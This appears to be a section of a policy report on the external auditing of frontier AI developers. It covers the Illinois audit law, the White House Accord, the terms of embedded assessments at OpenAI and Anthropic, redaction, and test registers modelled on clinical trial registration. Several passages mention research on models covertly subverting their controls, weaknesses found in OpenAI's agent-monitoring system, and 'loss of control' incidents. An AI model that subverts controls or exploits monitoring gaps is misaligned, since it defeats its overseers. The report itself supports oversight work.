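Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. Its size and computing thresholds match California's. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

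The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mostly means whether it has followed its own safety framework. A developer that promises only a few tests should pass if it runs them and reports them correctly. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls in detail, and may recommend improvements where the developer has departed from the rules. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to run capability evaluations or to judge whether the framework includes the right ones.

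Within that remit, the auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require it to read them on site without taking copies. The final report must describe the methods and the information reviewed, list the staff involved, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

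This arrangement includes half of the remedy proposed by Bolton and colleagues, because the developer can't make this year's fee depend on a favourable report. But the developer still chooses next year's auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be reappointed a reason to be lenient. A multi-year appointment by the state, or a requirement that developers explain any change of auditor, would weaken that incentive.

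Advocates had failed to get an audit requirement into the California and New York laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois's 2028 start date gives auditors about a year and a half from enactment to build expertise. Large accounting firms could probably meet the demand for compliance audits by then, since they already examine internal controls and can hire technical specialists. Teams able to challenge a developer's choice of capability tests will take longer to assemble.

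### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on a promise with no legal force. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord says legislators may eventually turn its measures into law.

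Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The outsider is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but the company decides what it intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not accept a common auditor or testing method. They did agree to meet regularly to develop standards.

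The board committee could become the most useful part of the Accord. In American listed companies, the board's audit committee, not the chief executive, appoints the financial auditor and sets its pay. The Accord gives its committee oversight and the right to receive reports, but not the power to appoint the auditor. A company could add that power without waiting for Congress. The directors would still answer to shareholders, who also profit from launching on time, but the executives responsible for the launch would no longer choose their own auditor.

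### Grading how far an audit went

A company can be called "audited" after a week of remote queries or after a year of work by auditors on the inside. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that develops auditing standards but doesn't carry out audits, wants to make the difference clear. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The fourth is continuous verification, designed to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

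Grades would help with the problem in Lizzeri's model, because customers could no longer mistake a cursory audit for a thorough one. They would also let an auditor with four days and a remote connection report its results without implying more confidence than it has. But a grade for depth doesn't show whether the auditor asked for the right metrics. An auditor could have full access for months and spend it checking a biology test that had become too easy for the model, so a list of the metrics should accompany the grade.

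If developers choose both the auditor and the level of audit, most will buy the lowest level that customers and regulators accept. A law could tie the level to what the developer claims. A company that says its model lacks a dangerous skill might need only the first level, since an outside team can test for the skill directly. A company that admits the model has the skill, and relies on its own monitoring to prevent misuse, would need a deeper audit, because outsiders can't test that monitoring without access to the company's internal systems.

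## Agreeing on access, redaction and publication

Until Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, outside auditors in the United States mostly see a developer's internal results on terms the developer has accepted. Those terms determine which measurements the auditor receives and which it may publish.

Several sets of terms became public in autumn 2026, when developers began to admit embedded assessors, outside auditors who work within a developer's premises and systems for a period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that September by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that many risks depend on how a developer uses and controls its own models. An auditor can't examine this remotely. On-site work also lets the developer keep tighter security over what it shows.

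### A promise and four pilots

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators at all the leading companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too, with "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms appear in that document, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blog thezvi reproduces long passages from the OpenAI and Apollo documents.

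| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, flagged behaviour | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
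| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, monitoring records | One training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety documents | No published results about internal-only models |
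| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

Apollo's team will provide about 24 person-months of work if everyone works throughout. In an earlier pilot, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, or about one and a half person-months in total.

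Anthropic also pledged to host embedded evaluators itself, and Amodei's September essay singled out METR as a suitable one. METR published an 11-week assessment of Anthropic on November 5, but this doesn't count towards the pledge because, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, the work was separate and had begun well before it (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The assessment does show that Anthropic will let a trusted auditor see a lot but publish little of it.

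### Scope

The scope clause can restrict an auditor's access more than any other clause. The auditor has no right to a metric outside the scope, so the developer never has to refuse a request for it.

The access OpenAI describes gives METR the data from one training run only. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns more, so it may find kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has never measured. Choosing the largest run is defensible because it probably produces one of the most capable models, and because a criterion like size leaves OpenAI less room to pick a well-behaved model.

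Apollo's scope consists of four claims instead:

- Training did not give the model a reason to subvert its controls.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

An audit scope defined by claims works like the "material" wording in a disclosure law. Any measurement that bears on a claim is relevant, even if the auditor didn't know about it when signing the agreement. The rest of the agreement still limits what the auditor can get, but the auditor has a much better argument for asking.

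In October, METR had proposed a broader method for alignment assessments, which would establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that the assessor would "ideally" have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal.

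ITPro reports that, in the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI over some 80 incidents that, according to the state's attorney general, showed a "loss of control". An assessor's findings about such incidents could end up in court. That would give any company's lawyers a reason to prefer a narrow scope, though nothing published shows that it affected the scope here.

None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the omission that troubles thezvi most. For example, a record of how often launches went ahead before a promised test had finished would fall outside all four scopes. GovAI recommends that embedded assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions placed on those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's first phase focuses mostly on alignment, and none of the four assessments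 focuses mainly on security controls.

### Models and data

OpenAI grants access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and its descriptions of the pilots repeatedly use the word "selected". This selection gives OpenAI the same discretion as a developer that chooses which test result to disclose.

Selection matters most for Transluce, because its job is to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If OpenAI had forty of these evaluations and showed Transluce ten, Transluce could tell whether the ten were well designed, but not whether the other thirty covered what the ten missed or had produced more alarming results. Even a list of all forty titles would help, and it would reveal few trade secrets.

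Transluce can read the raw written reasoning of the models it receives, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can also run some of its own tests on them, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's metrics. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how evaluation results inform release decisions, which may be the quickest way to find out which metrics OpenAI takes seriously.

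An agreement can limit selective disclosure by setting a criterion for what developers provide. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer provided its most capable internal model at the time, along with non-public information about the model's abilities and use. People can dispute which model is "most capable", but a developer can't meet that criterion with an old, harmless model.

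### The assessor's staff and their conflicts

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each staff member it embeds, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If OpenAI rejected the only staff member who understood a certain kind of test, Transluce might never ask for its results. The agreement could require OpenAI to give a written reason for each rejection and let Transluce publish the number of rejections.

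Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI's protocols therefore include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A cool-off period normally makes evaluators wait before taking a job where the information would be useful, so a long one may deter the specialists an auditor most needs.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has written a standard for such arrangements called AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It requires, among other things, that the developer exercise no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. One item on its checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation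 also works for the developer or its direct competitors. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses most of the conflicts that matter. Its employment question covers only simultaneous work, while the journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the correct answer on the checklist was "No". AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, though it isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Rules on staff also don't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

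The METR case is less serious than it sounds, because Bak-Coleman found the job talks in METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the form required. But a form that relies on evaluators to volunteer the important facts has the same weakness as voluntary disclosure by developers. Adding a look-back period and a question about job offers would take two lines.

Staufer and colleagues' audit cards serve a related purpose. An audit card is a short statement, attached to an evaluation report, of who did the work, what it covered and what access the testers had. A completed card would let readers see at once when a clean result came from selected data.

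### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an auditor about metrics that aren't on any list. An engineer might mention that an unfinished test gave a worrying result, and the auditor would then know what to ask for.

Apollo may speak to OpenAI employees on an approved list, and if anyone else approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

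An employee with bad news is unlikely to pass it on if management must hear about the conversation first. The list therefore makes auditors most likely to miss the results that managers would rather not discuss. A company can reasonably want to keep auditors out of unrelated secret projects, but it could do that by excluding certain topics without restricting whom auditors talk to.

Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

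In the case of the engineer's worrying test, Apollo could ask for the result, try to reproduce it, or ask OpenAI to attest to it. The rule therefore lets OpenAI keep the metric from the public for as long as Apollo has no evidence of its own. There are fair reasons for the rule. Engineers can be wrong about work outside their own team, and a published remark might identify the person who made it. Readers can also hold the company responsible if an attestation later proves false, which they can't do with gossip.

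But readers learn little from an attestation that "no severe incident occurred" unless they know what OpenAI counts as severe. An auditor should therefore draft the sentence and ask the company to accept or decline it. If the company drafts it, the auditor may get a true statement about a slightly different question.

METR had more freedom at Anthropic. It interviewed staff and ran informal polls on Slack, which let it publish an unusual metric. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. People judge their own productivity badly, so the figure is weak evidence of the actual speedup, but it is still valuable as a sign of how the people closest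 to the work see it. Under Apollo's rule, it might have needed an attestation.

### Payment and computing power

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for the computing and supplies the devices and workspace. Computing power directly affects results, as it did in the UK institute's simulated cyberattacks, so a developer can lower a danger score by limiting tokens, without hiding anything. The agreement should state the token allowance as a number and give the auditor the right to report that it ran out.

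### Requests for more access

No agreement can list in advance everything an auditor will need. Transluce can request more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

This right partly restores readers' ability to draw the inference that drives unraveling. Without it, a score missing from an auditor's report is even more ambiguous than a developer's silence, because the auditor may not have asked for it.

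Suppose an auditor could have examined 260 results, a fifth of them alarming. It asks for 100, including 20 alarming ones. The developer refuses those 20, plus 20 harmless ones that contain real trade secrets. The report therefore covers 60 results and omits 200.

| What the reader knows about an omitted result | Chance that it is alarming |
|---|---|
| Only that it is missing | 26% |
| That the auditor never asked for it | 20% |
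| That the developer refused it | 50% |

Without a log of requests, a reader can't tell the 40 refusals from the 160 results nobody asked for. With a log, a reader can treat a refusal as fairly strong evidence that the result is alarming. The developer then has a reason to release harmless results to avoid suspicion. If it released half of the harmless results it had been refusing, the chance that a result it still refused was alarming would rise to 67%.

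A developer can make its refusals uninformative by refusing whole categories of requests. If it declined all 100 requests as a matter of policy, a refused result would be no more likely to be alarming than any other. A ban on results about internal-only models has this effect, because it applies to good and bad results alike. The log also omits metrics the auditor never requested, either because it hadn't heard of them or because it expected a refusal and didn't want to annoy the developer.

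Vague descriptions also weaken the log. "We requested further evaluation data" could refer to a minor spreadsheet or to the one test that mattered. The agreement should let the auditor name the kind of result, the model and the date of the request, even if everything else is secret. Publishing the log as an appendix isn't enough, because readers may not see what a missing result implies. Many of the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiments were too trusting when information was withheld. The auditor should therefore state which conclusions it would have been willing to draw with the missing result, and which it now can't.

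### Redaction

Redaction rights affect only the public, since the auditor has already seen the material. The 2026 agreements differ more in what auditors can tell readers about the redacted material than in what developers can redact.

| Assessment | What the developer may redact or ask to redact | What the assessor may tell readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Sensitive information | Nothing on their own authority |
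| METR at Anthropic, August–October | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

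METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Keeping the full report private was mostly sensible, because it might have helped someone exploit the weaknesses. But the summary was also not allowed to disclose redactions, which is harder to defend. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed three technical details or the most serious finding, and saying that something was removed would seldom help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

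METR had that greater transparency at Anthropic. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this at the start and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

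Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would harm Anthropic commercially and give rivals a "roadmap", which would worsen the risks METR worries about. If AI is speeding up its own development, this argument is serious even though it also suits the company. But no one outside Anthropic and METR can confirm that it applies to each deleted passage.

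Apollo's agreement with OpenAI rules out redactions made "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Few companies would give that reason, and almost any bad result also contains something confidential they could cite instead, even if only the name of an internal test. The clause will therefore work only if Apollo can challenge particular deletions. It would be stronger if OpenAI had to propose a replacement for each deleted passage, such as a range instead of an exact score, and could remove the passage entirely only when no replacement was safe.

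### Publication and timing

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI prevents it from publishing any result about an internal-only model, even when the result contains no secret. The most capable models often stay internal for months, so the ban covers some of the results that matter most. A developer could also keep a model internal for longer to prevent a result from being published.

The METR assessment suggests that a complete ban isn't necessary. METR discussed several unreleased Anthropic models under codenames such as "Model 3" and gave the months their training ended. OpenAI could allow the same, or end the ban when the model is released or after a fixed number of months.

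Delaying publication is easier to justify than banning it when a report describes a flaw the developer can fix. The METR and Redwood summary appeared on October 22, ten weeks after their visit ended. OpenAI said that by then it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. An agreement that lets the developer delay publication for repairs should also let the auditor return to check the repairs, because otherwise the public learns of them only from the developer.

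Apollo will publish two reports from its four-month pilot, each covering methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. In a short pilot, the developer knows when the assessors will leave and can postpone an embarrassing test until then.

### Disputes

If Transluce objects to a refusal or redaction, it first raises it with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it may also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

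That last provision is valuable because people with some authority over the company will read the results about internal-only models, even though the public won't. Transluce describes the committee as independent of OpenAI's management, but it belongs to the foundation connected to the company, and the procedure includes no regulator or outside arbitrator.

Delays also help the developer. In a six-week pilot, a two-week dispute takes up a third of the visit, so a developer can withhold a metric as effectively by answering slowly as by refusing. The simplest fix is a deadline of a few working days, after which unanswered requests are logged as refusals.

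### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Critics point to the short visits, the lists of approved staff and the lack of Slack access. thezvi welcomes the pilots as useful work by credible partners, but considers them much less than Altman promised. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise, and thezvi worries that the company is retreating to them.

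Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the strongest objections. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the structure of the new assessments makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope, although Altman had promised much more.

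The ostensible reason for the dismissals was that the three had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. A company has to be able to act against employees who breach confidentiality, and someone who has lost a job may judge the former employer harshly. But even if the dismissals were fair, staff who saw them can't easily know which answers to an assessor are safe to give. In an access agreement, the developer could settle this by promising not to discipline anyone for answering an assessor truthfully on a subject within the scope. This would probably bring out more unknown metrics than a longer list of approved employees.

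OpenAI says in its defence that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI is largely right about standards. AEF-1 deals more with the evaluator's independence than with how much a developer should show, and GovAI's recommendations were two months old when OpenAI announced the pilots. The industry may well learn something from the four sets of terms OpenAI is trying. But the lack of standards doesn't explain the gap between the pilots and "employee-like access", because OpenAI already knows what its employees can see. The terms of the second Transluce assessment in 2027 will be a better test of whether access is deepening.

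### Conclusions that readers cannot check

An auditor that has seen private evidence can publish conclusions that readers have to take on trust, or it can limit itself to what readers can verify. The second policy lets outsiders find mistakes in the published data and protects them from being misled by an auditor that has become too friendly with the developer it audits. METR wrote that, after Anthropic's redactions, the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would help.

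Yet a rule against unverifiable conclusions would have left the public worse informed about Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but put the speedup below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

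The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't fully check either judgement, but without METR's review they would have had only Anthropic's version.

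How much a reader should rely on such a conclusion depends partly on whether it favors the developer. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a serious risk at 20%. An honest auditor reaches the right conclusion nine times out of ten, but there is a 20% chance that the auditor has been captured and will always report a low risk. A finding of low risk then reduces the reader's estimate to about 7%, compared with 3% if the auditor were certainly honest. A finding of high risk raises it to 69% in both cases, because a captured auditor would never publish that finding.

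METR's criticism of Anthropic's report needs less published evidence than METR's reassurance about catastrophic risk, but only if any bias is likely to favour the developer. A reader who suspects that METR's staff are inclined to see danger would instead want more evidence for the alarming findings.

An auditor can publish both kinds of conclusion if it labels which ones rest on data that readers can examine. For example, METR's assessment estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval shows readers how uncertain the estimate is, but they can't recalculate the estimate from scratch because it comes from Anthropic's own version of a public capability index. The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration relies much more on METR's judgement.

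Someone other than the developer and the first auditor should read the full text. A second auditor, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could read METR's 100 pages and publish a paragraph on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. That would expose Anthropic's secrets to a few more people, but the risk is small compared with publication. Redactions could also expire. A technique that would help rivals today may be common knowledge in a year, so an agreement could set a date on which the developer must justify each redaction again or lift it.

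## Checking that nothing relevant was withheld

A second auditor who read METR's full report on Anthropic could judge whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, but not whether Anthropic had given METR all the relevant evidence. Completeness is harder to check than accuracy. If a developer discloses a score of 42%, an auditor can rerun the test and see whether the result is close. If the developer ran another test and didn't disclose it, the auditor has no score to check and can discover the test only if someone recorded it.

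To check that a company's books leave out no sales, financial auditors pick delivery notes and look for the matching entries in the books. They work in the other direction, from entries to delivery notes, when they want to check that the recorded sales are real. Similarly, an AI auditor needs a separate record of which tests the developer ran, because it can't find a missing result by studying the results it received.

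### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine has the longest experience with such records. Researchers enter a trial's design and main outcome in a trial register before they know the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a private version long before public registers existed, because a company seeking approval for a drug must give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials.

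*Reporting bias in medical research* summarises a 2008 study in which Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published journal articles. Journals had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, journals never published 22, and 11 of the 14 they did publish conveyed a positive outcome. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's files showed 51%. The published trials also overstated the drugs' effect by 32%.

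Leaving a trial unpublished was only one way to hide it. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 trials, including those 74. Ten of the 105 were negative but appeared positive in print because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Companies also combined trials. According to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, and 23 of those appeared only in papers that pooled several trials. For most of the 23, no paper separately reported whether the drug beat a placebo. An AI developer could similarly hide a poor test result by reporting only an average over many tests.

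A public register lets readers see when a registered trial's results never appear or its main outcome changes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for the effect of registration in 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by an American government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) showed a significant benefit.

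Registration may not explain all of this association. Every trial in one group was registered and none in the other, so the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found no shift in how often trials used placebos, but new heart drugs were also becoming rarer. Several of the later trials had started in the early 1990s, before the register existed, so their researchers registered them before publication but not before the trial began. Results on other outcomes are a more direct sign of what registration prevents. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so researchers in almost half could have claimed success if they had been free to pick the outcome afterwards.

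Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the 2008 comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs, and exaggerated the drugs' effect half as much. The researchers think the new rules played a major part, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the improvement anyway.

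### Registers without enforcement

A 2007 American law required sponsors to register many clinical trials and post results within a year of completion. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials behind FDA approvals of drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions before and after the law took effect. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* made the same comparison for high-risk heart devices.

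| Trials supporting approval of | Registered, before the law | Registered, after | Results posted, before | Results posted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric drugs | 64% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Heart devices | 50% | 98% | 15% | 84% |

Compliance looks much worse across all the trials the law covers. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), searched the whole American register and found 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 63.8% of them, and for 40.9% on time. The US government had the worst record, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time. Companies did better than universities and other non-industry sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported.

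The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial, but DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that it had ever acted. Turner and colleagues noted that more than $5 billion in potential fines had gone uncollected by 2022. In March 2026, the agency wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors about more than 3,000 trials. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* gives the FDA's estimate that 29.6% of the trials required to report had posted no results. The March letters were reminders rather than formal notices, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent formal letters to two companies in October.

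Registration seems to have worked best when trial sponsors needed something from whoever checked the register. Companies needed the FDA to approve their products. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. Even so, *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that only 52% of trials published in 2015 were registered, up from 25% in 2005. An AI test register would therefore work better if a missing entry could delay a release or an auditor's report than if the only penalty were a fine that nobody collects.

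Definitions also limit what a register catches. The American one lists more than 500,000 studies, but most fall outside the reporting duty, including the earliest trials of a drug in humans, as *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains. An AI developer could similarly avoid reporting an alarming run by calling it "exploratory". The American law's rule that sponsors are held to whatever they entered in the register, even if the entry is wrong, is worth copying because it stops them from escaping a deadline by keeping poor records.

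### When a test takes minutes

A developer could run an AI test, see an alarming score, change the harness and register a milder version of the test, all within an hour. A company would struggle to do this secretly with a clinical trial, which takes years and involves hospitals and patients. To keep AI developers from doing it, they should have to file their test plans before training produces the model they expect to release. They could still try out tests on earlier checkpoints, so registration isn't enough on its own.

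A developer may run thousands of tests on one model, too many for people to fill in a form for each. It makes more sense to register by hand the few dozen tests that the developer's safety claims depend on and let software record the rest.

Auditors also benefit from how quickly many AI tests can be repeated. Repeating a clinical trial can cost millions, so a trial register has to contain the results. An auditor with access to the model can often repeat an AI test in an afternoon, so knowing the test's name is almost as useful as knowing its result. This depends on the developer keeping the old checkpoints and the test code, which the rules should require. Some tests are also slow to repeat. A study of whether a model helps volunteers carry out laboratory work, for instance, takes almost as long to repeat as it did to run.

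### Logs, samples and reruns

A log that nobody can secretly edit is the software equivalent of a register. Each entry includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the match with all the later ones. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day, it can't secretly rewrite the whole chain either. The log reveals when a developer deletes a bad run after seeing the score, but it doesn't reveal runs that were never entered, and an engineer can still disguise a dangerous-capability test by giving it an uninformative name.

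The log should therefore record every job that loads the model, whatever its purpose. An auditor can compare the total computing time in the log with the data centre's own usage records. A large difference would show that some jobs are missing, but a short test on a few hundred questions could easily use too little computing time to be noticed.

If a log has 5,000 entries, for example, the auditor can't read them all, so it picks entries at random and checks whether the test in each one appears in the list the developer disclosed.

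| Entries sampled | Chance of finding at least one of 50 undisclosed tests | Chance of finding a single undisclosed test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 2% |
| 300 | 96% | 6% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 20% |

Sampling is likely to catch a developer that habitually leaves out tests, but it can easily miss a single hidden result. The auditor can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from the jobs where a hidden result would matter most, such as those run on the release candidate in the month before launch.

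Independent reruns check whether disclosed scores are accurate and can expose low scores caused by weak elicitation. They can reveal a withheld result only if the auditor happens to choose that test. Rerunning only the tests in the developer's report cannot uncover withheld results, so the auditor should also choose some tests from the log and add some of its own.

### Staff who know

When managers agree in conversation not to run a test, those present know about it, but no log records it. A statement that nothing relevant was withheld, signed by a named executive, makes one of them answerable. The executive also has to ask around before signing, which catches results that a team forgot to pass on or didn't think relevant. American chief executives have had to certify their companies' financial reports in this way since 2002.

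The executive should sign a statement that the attached list includes every test of the four named risks on this model and its earlier checkpoints, finished or not, and every measurement that the people who approved the release looked at. A later investigator could check these facts, whereas a statement that "we have disclosed all material evaluations" would let the executive decide what was material. The executive could still sign honestly if a junior engineer knew of a result that never reached management.

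A whistleblower channel can reach that engineer. It's the only one of these tools that can reveal a metric that nobody recorded and the auditor has never heard of. As in an interview with an embedded assessor, the engineer only has to name the test, not leak documents.

California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the Act protects only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a developer may not violate it by keeping a result from an auditor it hired voluntarily. An access agreement could therefore let any employee contact the auditor about missing tests. After OpenAI's dismissal of the three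 safety researchers, a vague assurance would probably persuade few employees to do so.

Tips can be wrong or malicious, and an engineer may report a strange result without knowing that a colleague has already explained it. The auditor should treat a tip as a reason to investigate, not as a finding.

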